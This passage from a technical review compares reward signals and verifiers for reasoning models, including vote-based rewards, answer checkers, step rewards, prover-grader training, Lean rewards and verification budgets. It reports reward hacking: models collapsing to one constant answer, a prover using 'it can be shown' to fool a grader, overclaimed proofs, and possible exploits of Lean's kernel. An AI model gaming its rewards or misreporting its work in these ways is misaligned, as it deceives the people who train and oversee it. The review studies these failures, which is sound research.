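A reward model's score can also serve as the reward, but training then pushes the generator toward solutions that the reward model overrates, just as best-of-N selection favors them. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, that rewards become easier to exploit as they depend less on independent evidence. Agreement among a model's own answers provides no such evidence, whereas Lean's acceptance of a proof provides a great deal.

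### Rewarding agreement

Test-time reinforcement learning treats the majority answer as if it were correct. Because it needs no answer key, developers can train the model on the same problems they want it to answer. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests a version in which the model writes 16 solutions to each problem. A solution gets a reward of 1 if it has the most common answer and 0 otherwise.

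If the most common answer is right, this training can make a single solution about as accurate as a vote. On the counting problem, it would make the model answer 8 more consistently. But the reward measures only agreement, which a model can achieve by giving the same answer to every problem.

Rahman and colleagues observed this when they trained Qwen2.5-3B on science problems. Accuracy improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 training steps. By step 846, the model gave 0 as its final answer both to a problem about preparing a sugar solution and to one about the maximum speed of a wheel, even though its reasoning contained the correct results, 68.4 grams and τ₀/k. Both solutions received the full reward because all the others in their groups also ended in 0.

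The collapse is hard to reverse. Once every solution gives the answer 0, all the rewards are equal, so all the advantages are zero. Only a small penalty for drifting from the original model still pulls the trained model back toward it.

Of the models tested, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra pretraining on mathematics, showed lasting improvement with this reward. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct became worse at mathematics while its training reward rose. Rewarding a model for concentrating its probability on few possible next tokens caused performance to collapse in every setting tested. A rising reward is therefore poor evidence of progress, and developers need separate problems with known answers to detect a collapse.

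### Comparing answers with a key

A known answer prevents this kind of collapse, since answering 0 to everything would earn almost nothing. But a program still has to compare each solution's final answer with the key, and it can reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. He and colleagues list more accurate verifiers among the steps they took to improve training quality.

If the answer key has √117 and the program compares answers as text, the program rejects the equal answer 3√13, and training lowers the probability of a correct solution. The model may learn to write answers in the form the program accepts, which raises measured accuracy without improving the mathematics.

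False acceptances can do more damage. If a program accepted any solution whose last line contained the right number, "The answer is 8, 12 or 16" would pass whenever one of the three was correct. Training would then make such lists more common, because they earn the reward more often than a single guess. Numerical tolerances carry a smaller risk. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) accepts any answer within 0.00001 of the key, which is harmless for most grade-school problems.

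Some models still improve when many of the answer keys in their training data are wrong. Rahman and colleagues replaced the keys for some of their 2,048 training problems with the model's most common wrong answer. With up to 30% of the keys wrong, most models did about as well on test problems as with correct keys. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science even at 70%, while Llama models got worse at 50% and above.

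Training on a wrong label for one problem doesn't necessarily make the model worse at others. One possible reason is that wrong answers to different problems come from different mistakes, while correct solutions share methods the model can reuse. Training may also bring out abilities the model already has, which even a poor reward can do. Neither effect would help much when one bad strategy earns the reward on every problem.

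An answer key also can't distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky or memorized answer. In another experiment, Rahman and colleagues trained models on only eight mathematics problems and had OpenAI's o3 judge whether the reasoning in correct solutions supported their answers. o3 found supporting reasoning much less often in solutions from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct than in those from the Qwen models. The Llama model was close to its maximum reward after 55 steps, by which point it had gained 10.8 points on MATH-500. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps to get close to its maximum and gained 29.7 points. The researchers conclude that the Llama model had largely memorized the eight answers.

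They tested this explanation by changing what the Llama base model learned before reinforcement learning. They took 43,500 problems with reasoning that ended in the correct answer, and trained one copy of the model on the full reasoning and another on the final solutions alone. Training on the full reasoning made the model's reasoning support its answers more often, and reinforcement learning then improved the model even with majority vote as the reward. The gains were largest when the model had first been trained on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. This is also evidence that filtering by final answer can produce useful training data, even though it doesn't check the reasoning.

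### Rewarding steps

Step rewards give partial credit, which can help when few solutions reach the right answer. Palandye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on GSM8K. Their process reward is the share of steps that match a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. They combined it with a reward for the final answer:

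R = λ × (process reward) + (1 − λ) × (outcome reward).

| Weight on steps (λ) | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| 0 (final answer only) | 53.75% |
| 0.1 | 49.30% |
| 0.5 | 57.40% |
| 0.9 | 61.10% |
| 1 (steps only) | 63.73% |

The ten-point gap between the two pure rewards is too large to be explained by which 1,319 problems were in the test set. But each figure comes from a single training run, so how much results vary between runs is unknown, and the dip at 0.1 may well be due to chance.

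Better answers did not come with better reasoning. On 45 test problems, 22% of the solutions from the model trained on steps alone were logically well formed, compared with 40% for the model trained on final answers and 60% for the one with λ = 0.9. With the process reward, 64% of steps matched the reference, compared with 77% with the outcome reward, and solution lengths deviated more from the reference. These measurements contradict the abstract by Palandye and colleagues, which says the process reward gave more valid steps and lengths closer to the reference. Rewarding every matching step seems to encourage the model to write too many steps.

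Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, report that no process reward they tried was effective on either of their tasks with any of three models of 0.6 to 3 billion parameters. They split solutions into steps by sentence, line or explicit markers, and scored the steps with a language-model judge, by matching intermediate values, or by the model's uncertainty. They give no figures for these attempts.

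In one task, the model has to find the price of a dish from sentences that relate the prices of 15 dishes. It must follow a chain of 5 to 14 equations and ignore the irrelevant ones. In half the problems a necessary equation is missing, and the right answer is "Unknown". In the other task, the model has to decide whether a conclusion follows from a chain of 15 logical rules.

The tasks explain the difference better than the form of the reward or model size does. Matching intermediate values is close to what worked on GSM8K, so the form of the reward is probably not the cause, and the models that failed were larger. Most GSM8K solutions have two to five steps in a fairly standard order, and the small model could solve a third of the problems before training. On the price puzzles with an answer, the untrained models were right less than 1% of the time. On the price puzzles, a model can also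 solve many irrelevant equations correctly without getting closer to the answer, and if the answer is "Unknown", it has to establish that no chain of equations leads to the dish.

When rewarded only for the final answer, all three models learned to answer "Unknown" every time, scoring 100% on the problems without an answer and 0% on the rest. As with the answer 0, training amplified the easiest rewarded response, although here the answer key limited the reward to half the problems.

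Liu and colleagues fixed much of this by adding a correct reference solution to each group of five sampled ones. If all five are wrong, the reference solution gets an advantage of 2.24 and the others −0.45, so the model still learns from the group. Accuracy on the price puzzles rose from 50.0% to 99.3% for Qwen-3-1.7B, but only to 60.6% for the smaller Qwen-3-0.6B. The method needs a full worked solution for every training problem.

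### Training a prover and a grader together

Proof problems often have no final answer to compare, so a grader must supply the reward. If the grader stays fixed while the prover improves, the prover can learn to exploit the grader's weaknesses, as MiniMax's earlier model did by writing "it can be shown" in place of the hard steps. *DeepSeekMath-V2* describes a way to keep improving the grader.

The team collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Experts scored a sample of these 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for a fundamentally flawed one. The team then trained a model to grade proofs, with a reward of 1 minus the difference between its score and the expert's. Under this reward, a grader could give a bad proof the right score while inventing errors. The team therefore trained a second grader to judge whether the listed errors exist and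 justify the score, and multiplied the first grader's reward by this judgment. The average quality of the first grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of scoring accuracy, though it was the second grader that measured this quality.

The prover writes a proof followed by an assessment of its own work. Its reward is

0.76 × (grader's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment),

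where the quality is high only if the prover's score for itself matches the grader's and the errors it lists are real. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the prover admits the flaws and nothing if it claims the proof is perfect. Without such training, the prover tended to call its proofs correct even when the grader easily found errors.

In each cycle, the team trained the grader first, then started the prover from the grader's parameters. The team then used filtering to produce a model that combined grading and proving skills, and the next grader started from that model.

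The improved prover makes subtler errors, so the grader needs new labels. To produce them, the system analyzes each new proof n times and has the second grader check every reported error m times. If the second grader confirms at least k of the analyses with the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms none of the reported errors, the proof gets a 1. Otherwise, the team discards the proof or sends it to experts.

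Suppose one analysis has a 5% chance of finding a gap in a proof, and the system uses n = 64 and k = 3. If the second grader makes no mistakes and the analyses are independent, the proof gets the correct low score 63% of the time, is sent to experts or discarded 34% of the time, and gets a perfect score 4% of the time. With m = 8, a proof could need up to 576 model calls. Training on these labels lets the grader find, in a single analysis, more of the gaps that previously took 64 analyses to find. But if no analysis finds the gap, the label is 1 and the next grader is trained to accept the proof.

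This procedure replaced human labels entirely in the last two cycles. The team reports that the procedure's labels agreed well with expert judgments, but gives no figure.

The finished model solved five of the six problems at IMO 2025 and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Experts graded these proofs. The model also relied on a very large search at test time, so these results don't measure the benefit of the training alone. On 91 easier problems without that search, it beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the final version of the team's own grader judged the proofs. The model had an advantage there because it was trained to satisfy successive versions of that grader.

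### Rewarding proofs that Lean accepts

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) presents AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learns to write proofs in Lean. The result of Lean's check can serve directly as a reward, for example 1 for an accepted proof and 0 for anything else. A proof with a gap gets no reward, however persuasive it is. The prover could still get the reward by exploiting a bug in Lean's kernel, and training would then make the exploit more common, so the checks for untrusted proofs matter here too.

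The weakness of this reward is its sparsity. A proof with 199 valid lines and one gap gets the same reward of 0 as nonsense. If a prover succeeds once in 1,000 attempts at a theorem, a group of eight attempts contains no accepted proof 99.2% of the time, and the system must generate and check 1,000 attempts on average to get one reward.

A large supply of theorems makes it easier to train a prover, because the prover will be able to prove some of them at every stage. According to a Nature Asia press release (2025), AlphaProof trained on 80 million statements that a machine had translated into formal language.

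Many such translations may be unfaithful, but this does less harm in training than in selection. If a translator states the counting problem over the natural numbers instead of the integers, a selector can't use the resulting proof that the count is 4, but a prover can still learn from it because the theorem is true, the proof is valid, and the methods carry over to the integers. But false statements still waste attempts unless the system also tries to disprove them, and vacuous ones are poor practice for proving ordinary theorems.

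Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a separate geometry system had together solved four of the six problems from IMO 2024, a score equivalent to a silver medal. Solving them took several days of computation, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025), while human contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

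## Verification cost and combinations of selectors

A selector is worth running only if it improves accuracy more than using the same computation elsewhere, such as for sampling more solutions. The table compares the selectors for N candidates, and "Guarantee" means what a favorable result establishes.

| Selector | Input | Extra model calls | Guarantee | Main false acceptance | Main false rejection | Proof problems |
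|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Final answers | None | None | A common wrong answer | A rare correct answer | No |
| Debate, T rounds | All solutions | N × T long calls | None | Agents copy a wrong majority | Correct agents change their answers | Not if it ends in a vote |
| Outcome reward model | Whole solution | N short calls | Statistical | A polished wrong solution | An unfamiliar correct one | Poorly, since its labels come from final answers |
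| Process reward model | Solution, by step | N short calls | Statistical | A wrong step that looks routine | A long solution with one underrated step | Partly |
| Written critique, K per candidate | Whole solution | N × K long calls | Statistical | A gap that every critique misses | A mistaken objection | Yes |
| Code execution | Answer, calculation or constructed object | One per problem to several per candidate | Exact for what the program tests | The program tests the wrong thing | The program has a bug | Only calculations and constructions |
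| Lean | Problem and final answers | Translation plus proof attempts | Exact for the formal statement | An unfaithful statement | The prover finds no proof | Only proofs written in Lean |

A statistical guarantee is an error rate measured on similar problems, and it may not hold for new ones. Verifier calls also differ greatly in how much computation they need. A reward model processes a solution once and returns scores, while a written critique can be longer than the solution itself.

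### More candidates or more checking

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared majority voting with written critiques at equal computation. They measured cost as

C = S(1 + λV),

where S is the number of solutions, V the number of critiques of each, and λ the length of a critique relative to a solution. A vote uses no critiques, so it costs S. With λ = 2 and V = 32, each candidate costs 65 units, and the price of eight checked candidates would pay for a vote among 520.

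With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 128 MATH problems, best-of-N with 32 critiques per solution matched the vote with a quarter as many solutions. That looks efficient until one counts the critiques, which make it about 16 times as expensive. Even with a better choice of V, the critiques needed 8 times the vote's computation to match it. The other models gave similar results:

| Model writing and checking | Problems | Computation to match the vote | Computation for the reported gain | Gain over the vote |
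|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to verify | MATH | 8 × | 128 × | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to verify | AIME 2024 | 16 × | 256 × | nearly double |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, trained to verify | MATH | 64 × | 512 × | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted only | MATH | 4 × | 64 × | 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, prompted only | AIME 2025 | 4 × | 16 × | 2.5% |

The ranking changes because the vote stops improving. For Llama-3.1-8B, voting accuracy leveled off at around 128 solutions, after which only a different kind of information could raise it. The critiques helped most on the hardest MATH problems, with a relative gain of up to 30%. Some gains in the table are tiny, however. The 1.7% gain, if it is in percentage points, is about two of the 128 problems.

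For a system that uses critiques, Singhi and colleagues estimate that the best number of solutions grows as C^0.57 and the best number of critiques per solution as C^0.39, where C is the compute available. With ten times the compute, the system should sample about 3.7 times as many solutions and generate about 2.5 times as many critiques of each.

Reward models change this comparison because they cost so little. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that scores a solution in one pass. They compared it with Heimdall, a 32-billion-parameter model that writes critiques. A 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model supplied the candidates for AIME 2025. These are the costs for 32 candidates, in floating-point operations (FLOPs) and in time on one graphics processor:

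| Task | FLOPs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Write the 32 solutions | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 24 minutes |
| Score each in one pass | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 1.7 seconds |
| Write one critique of each | 3.1 × 10¹⁶ | – |
| Write two critiques of each | – | 57 minutes |

The one-pass scores add 2% to the computation, but they help only in combination with the vote. With 32 candidates, the vote scored 66.6%, best-of-N 60.8% and the weighted vote 68.8%. A rule called pessimistic verification did slightly better, at 69.1%. It returns the answer with the highest value of

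mean score − α ln N / (n + 1),

where n is the number of candidates with that answer and α sets the penalty for rare answers. Montgomery and colleagues used α = 0.5. With the outcome reward model's scores given earlier for the counting problem, that setting narrowly returns 16. Values from about 0.55 to 2.3 return 12, and larger ones return 8, so the rule needs tuning like the other weighted votes.

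Heimdall did best with two critiques per candidate. Combining the vote with the scores that take less compute was still more accurate than using two critiques at budgets below 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs or 22.5 minutes, roughly what it takes to sample 30 to 35 solutions. Above those budgets, the two critiques were more accurate. With one critique per candidate, Heimdall was less accurate than the combined method at every number of candidates tested, up to 128.

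The paper's headline advantage of 15.3 points applies at 13.8 minutes. By the paper's own timings, Heimdall's method can write and check only about one solution in that time, so it has nothing to select between. At 15.7 minutes the method can handle four solutions, and the advantage shrinks to 2.8 points.

*Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (2026) treats outcome and process checking as two ends of one scale. Its granularity g runs from 0, a single check of the whole solution, to 1, a check after every step. A budget C then pays for

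N = C / (C_gen + c₀ + c₁g)

candidates, where C_gen is the cost of writing one, c₀ the fixed cost of checking it and c₁ the added cost of checking every step. If these are 1, 0.1 and 0.9, a budget of 100 pays for 90 candidates checked once or 50 checked at every step. The model assumes that finer checking is never less accurate. The earlier comparisons on subjects outside mathematics, where process models did no better than outcome models, give reason to doubt this.

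### Planning from a labeled sample

Iyengar proposes choosing the split by measurement. His planner, SPLIT, uses a pilot set of problems with known answers, usually with 32 sampled solutions per problem, and the checker's verdict on each solution. From these it estimates how solve rates vary between problems, how often two models fail on the same problems, and how often the checker accepts correct solutions and how often it accepts wrong ones. It then uses the success formula to predict the accuracy of every combination of models, samples and checks within the budget, and picks the one with the highest prediction.

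Iyengar tested the choices on problems outside the pilot. Across all his settings, the planner scored 0.02 to 0.8 percentage points below the best combination in hindsight, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. The table gives the loss in points for some of these settings. A dash means a rule doesn't apply.

| Rule | MATH, simulated checker | MATH-500, model judges | GPQA, model judges |
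|---|---|---|---|
| SPLIT | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Growth rates from Singhi and colleagues | 11.95 | 0.05 | 1.20 |
| Always use the strongest model | 12.35 | – | – |
| One check per candidate | – | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Nine checks per candidate | – | 1.69 | 3.84 |

The two losses of about 12 points exaggerate the planner's advantage. At the smallest budgets, a single solution from Llama-3-70B-Instruct cost more than the budget, so these rules returned nothing. Any developer would have switched to a cheaper model, as the planner did. The GPQA results are better evidence because there the rules differ only in how they divide an adequate budget.

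The planner can choose well even when its forecasts are poor. On MATH, its largest error in predicting accuracy averaged 11.1 points, but most of the error was the same for all the combinations, so it didn't change their order. The planner also needs a suitable model of the checker. On software repairs, a version that assumed the same error rates for every problem lost 2.36 points, while one that let them vary lost 0.33. The pilot's problems and models must also be similar to those in actual use.

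### Combining weak verifiers

Weaver, a method by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, uses 33 open reward models and language-model judges. It turns their scores into yes-or-no verdicts, discards the least useful models, and weights the rest by their estimated accuracy.

It estimates accuracy mainly from how often the checkers agree. Suppose half the candidates are correct, and three checkers make independent errors at the same rate on right and wrong candidates. If aᵢ is the accuracy of checker i, the probability that checkers i and j agree is

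½ + ½(2aᵢ − 1)(2aⱼ − 1).

Suppose the first and second verifiers agree on 74% of candidates, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. If all three do better than guessing, their accuracies must be 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. When the first rejects a candidate and the other two accept it, a plain vote accepts it two to one. But the odds that it is correct are only (4 × 7/3)/9, or about 1.04 to 1. Weaver solves a larger version of this problem numerically, allowing different error rates on right and wrong candidates. It needs known answers for only about 1% of the problems, to estimate the share of correct candidates.

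With 100 candidates per problem from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, Weaver scored 93.4% on MATH-500, compared with 83.0% for majority vote. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct candidate, was 98.6%. Across four benchmarks, Weaver averaged 87.7% and majority vote averaged 72.2%.

The weak point is the assumption that checkers make errors independently. If two checkers accept the same wrong answers, their agreement makes both look more accurate than they are. Iyengar found such shared errors among the judges in Weaver's released data. The gain on GPQA is also uncertain, because Saad-Falcon and colleagues report 72.1% on its "Diamond" subset, while Iyengar's test on a larger set of questions found 43%.

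Running all 33 checkers on 100 candidates takes 3,300 calls per problem. To avoid this, the team trained a single model with about 400 million parameters to imitate Weaver's combined score. The smaller model kept 98.2% of Weaver's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, although the team trained it on 80% of that benchmark and tested it on the other 20%.

The paper reports a 99.97% reduction in compute, but its totals of 35.35 and 1.01 exaFLOPs (10¹⁸ operations) per problem imply about 97%. Both figures can be right if the totals include the compute used to generate the candidate solutions, which the small model doesn't reduce. The paper also reports that the small model adds only 0.57% to that compute, which fits this reading. If so, the full set of checkers uses about 34 times as much compute as generating the solutions.

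### A cascade

A cascade first runs selectors that use little compute and saves those that use more for the problems that need them. One possible design begins with a vote and uses a reward model's scores when the vote is split. It runs a program where code can check the answer, and attempts a Lean proof where an error would have serious consequences.

The costs below are invented for illustration. One unit is the cost of sampling one solution, and the cascade handles 1,000 problems.

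| Stage | Problems | Units per problem | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample eight solutions and vote | 1,000 | 8 | 8,000 |
| Score the eight in one pass, if the vote is split | 300 | 0.16 | 48 |
| Write and run a check, if the vote is split and code applies | 200 | 2 | 400 |
| Translate the problem and attempt Lean proofs, if an error is expensive | 50 | 100 | 5,000 |
| Total | | | 13,448 |

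The average is 13.4 units per problem, and attempting Lean proofs for all 1,000 problems would raise it to at least 108. The Lean stage is worthwhile only if errors do enough harm. If 10% of the answers that reach it are wrong and it corrects 30% of those, it prevents three errors per 100 problems it checks and uses about 3,300 units for each error prevented.

On the counting problem, the vote is split four to three to one, so the system goes on to the scores and the program, which can both lead to 12. If seven of the eight solutions had answered 8, the system would have returned 8 without running the program. Programs take little compute, so it makes sense to run them even when the vote is clear. If code could check 600 of the 1,000 problems, checking all of them would add 800 units, about 6% of the total. Because a clear vote can be wrong, the use of the Lean stage should also depend on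 how serious an error would be, not on whether the vote was split.

How promising should a candidate be before the system pays for an expensive check? Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, answer this for a final checker that makes no mistakes. The system draws candidates, checks those whose cheap score exceeds a threshold, and stops at the first success. If q is the share of candidates above the threshold and s the share that are both above it and correct, the expected cost is

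(cost of a candidate + q × cost of a check) / s.

Suppose generating a candidate takes 1 unit of compute, checking it takes 10, and 10% of candidates are correct. If the system checks every candidate, finding a correct one takes (1 + 10)/0.1 = 110 units on average. A threshold that passes 20% of candidates, including 80% of the correct ones, lowers this to (1 + 2)/0.08 = 37.5. A much stricter threshold that passes only 2% of candidates, half of them correct, raises it to 120 because the system has to generate many more candidates.

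Dughmi and colleagues prove that the best policy checks a candidate exactly when its chance of success exceeds the cost of a check divided by the expected total cost. For example, if the cost of a check is 10 and the lowest possible expected total cost is 37.5, a candidate is worth checking when its chance of success is above 10/37.5, or about 27%.

These chances are unknown in practice, so the paper's algorithm, ADAP, works in rounds of increasing size, each time drawing more candidates and checking the ones with the highest scores. In tests on problems from HMMT, a competition for high-school students, with a process reward model as the low-cost scorer, ADAP's average cost was 1,819 units. Settings with fixed numbers of candidates and checks cost at least 4,597 units if they succeeded in every trial, and the best fixed setting at ADAP's cost succeeded in only 74.4% of trials.

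The "checker" in this test compared answers with the answer key, so it never accepted a wrong one. The test also left out 33 of the 60 problems because none of their 512 sampled solutions was correct. On such a problem, ADAP would keep using compute until stopped, so a cascade needs a compute limit and a rule for declining to answer.

In the invented cascade, sampling takes 60% of the budget, so sampling less on easy problems could save more than refining the later stages. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OptScale*, estimate the distribution of a process reward model's scores on each problem while sampling. To have probability α of at least one score above a target, the system needs

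N ≥ ln(1 − α) / ln F

candidates, where F is the share of scores below the target. With α = 0.95, this is four candidates if 60% of scores exceed the target and 14 if 20% do. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model on AIME 2024, one version of the method matched the 80.0% of best-of-64 with 46% fewer tokens. The rule guarantees a high score, not a correct answer.

Systems can also save computation within a single solution or a single checker. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (Qu, 2026) filters and ranks intermediate steps before verification. On MATH, this used 44% fewer verifier calls and was more accurate than best-of-N or voting. *Solve-Detect-Verify* (Zhong, Li and colleagues) uses a verifier that can switch between a quick check and a slow one.

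### Auditing a cheap checker with a costly one

A method too slow or expensive to use on every answer, such as expert review, can still be used to estimate the share of wrong answers among those a routine checker accepts. An expert reviews a random sample of the accepted answers. If 12 of 400 prove wrong, the estimated share is 3%, with a 95% interval of about 1.7% to 5.2%. The expert's own mistakes affect this estimate. If the expert misses a fifth of the wrong answers, finding 12 suggests that the sample contains about 15.

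The 3% is one minus the precision ceiling, not the false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts. Suppose the checker accepted 8,000 of 10,000 answers, and about 240 of the accepted answers are wrong. If 800 of the 2,000 rejected answers are also wrong, the false acceptance rate is 240/1,040, or 23%. If 1,800 are wrong, the rate is 240/2,040, or 12%. To estimate this rate, an auditor has to sample rejected answers too.

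The sample must also include answers that are hard to audit. If the auditor counts only answers that Lean can prove, and the formal statements are faithful, the audit will find no errors. Counting every answer that Lean can prove or refute is better but still biased. Suppose 280 of the 400 answers are to easy problems and include three errors, and the other 120 are to hard problems and include nine. If Lean can settle 80% of the easy cases and 10% of the hard ones, the auditor can expect about 3.3 errors among 236 settled cases, or 1.4%, which is less than half the true rate of 3%.

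A person should therefore examine the unsettled cases. If nobody does, the auditor should report the range of error rates that remain possible. With three errors found and 164 cases unsettled, the error rate could be from 0.75% to 42%, before accounting for sampling error.

If auditing each answer takes 100 units, the same as the Lean stage, auditing 400 answers would take 40,000 units, about three times what the whole cascade uses for 1,000 problems. An audit this large makes sense as an occasional test whose result applies to many later answers.

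### Results on stronger models

Most of these experiments used open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, which are much weaker than the models that developers deploy in 2026. *OptScale*, by Wang and colleagues, used the same process reward model throughout, so its tables show how much the choice of selector matters as the generator improves. Accuracies are in percent, with 64 candidates for the first two generators and 60 for the third.

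| Generator | MATH-500, vote | MATH-500, best-of-N | AIME 2024, vote | AIME 2024, best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 60.8 | 68.8 | 6.7 | 13.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 93.4 | 94.0 | 60.0 | 80.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 95.4 | 94.8 | 70.0 | 76.7 |

On MATH-500, best-of-N raised the weakest generator's score by eight points and slightly lowered the score of the strongest, which had little room to improve. On the harder AIME problems, it still helped QwQ-32B, but by only two problems out of 30. How much a selector helps seems to depend on how hard the problems are for the generator, so a strong model that gains little on an easy benchmark may still benefit on a harder one.

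The USAMO results of MiniMax's M3, a 2026 model, are more direct evidence, because selection cost it four points there.

The budgets at which the ranking changes probably don't carry over from one model to another. Critiques needed 4 times the vote's computation to match it with QwQ-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 8 to 64 times with the smaller models. Stronger models may write better critiques, but these two models' critiques were also shorter relative to their solutions, so the comparison doesn't isolate critique quality.

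Error rates also need to be measured again when the generator changes. Iyengar compared wrong MATH-500 answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at a fixed score threshold. For 16 of 19 reward models, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often. After he reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, this was true for only nine of the 19, about what chance would give. A developer who switches to a stronger generator can therefore correct much of this problem by resetting the threshold, but needs new labeled answers to do so. Iyengar notes that a fixed set of pass-or-fail tests has no threshold to reset.
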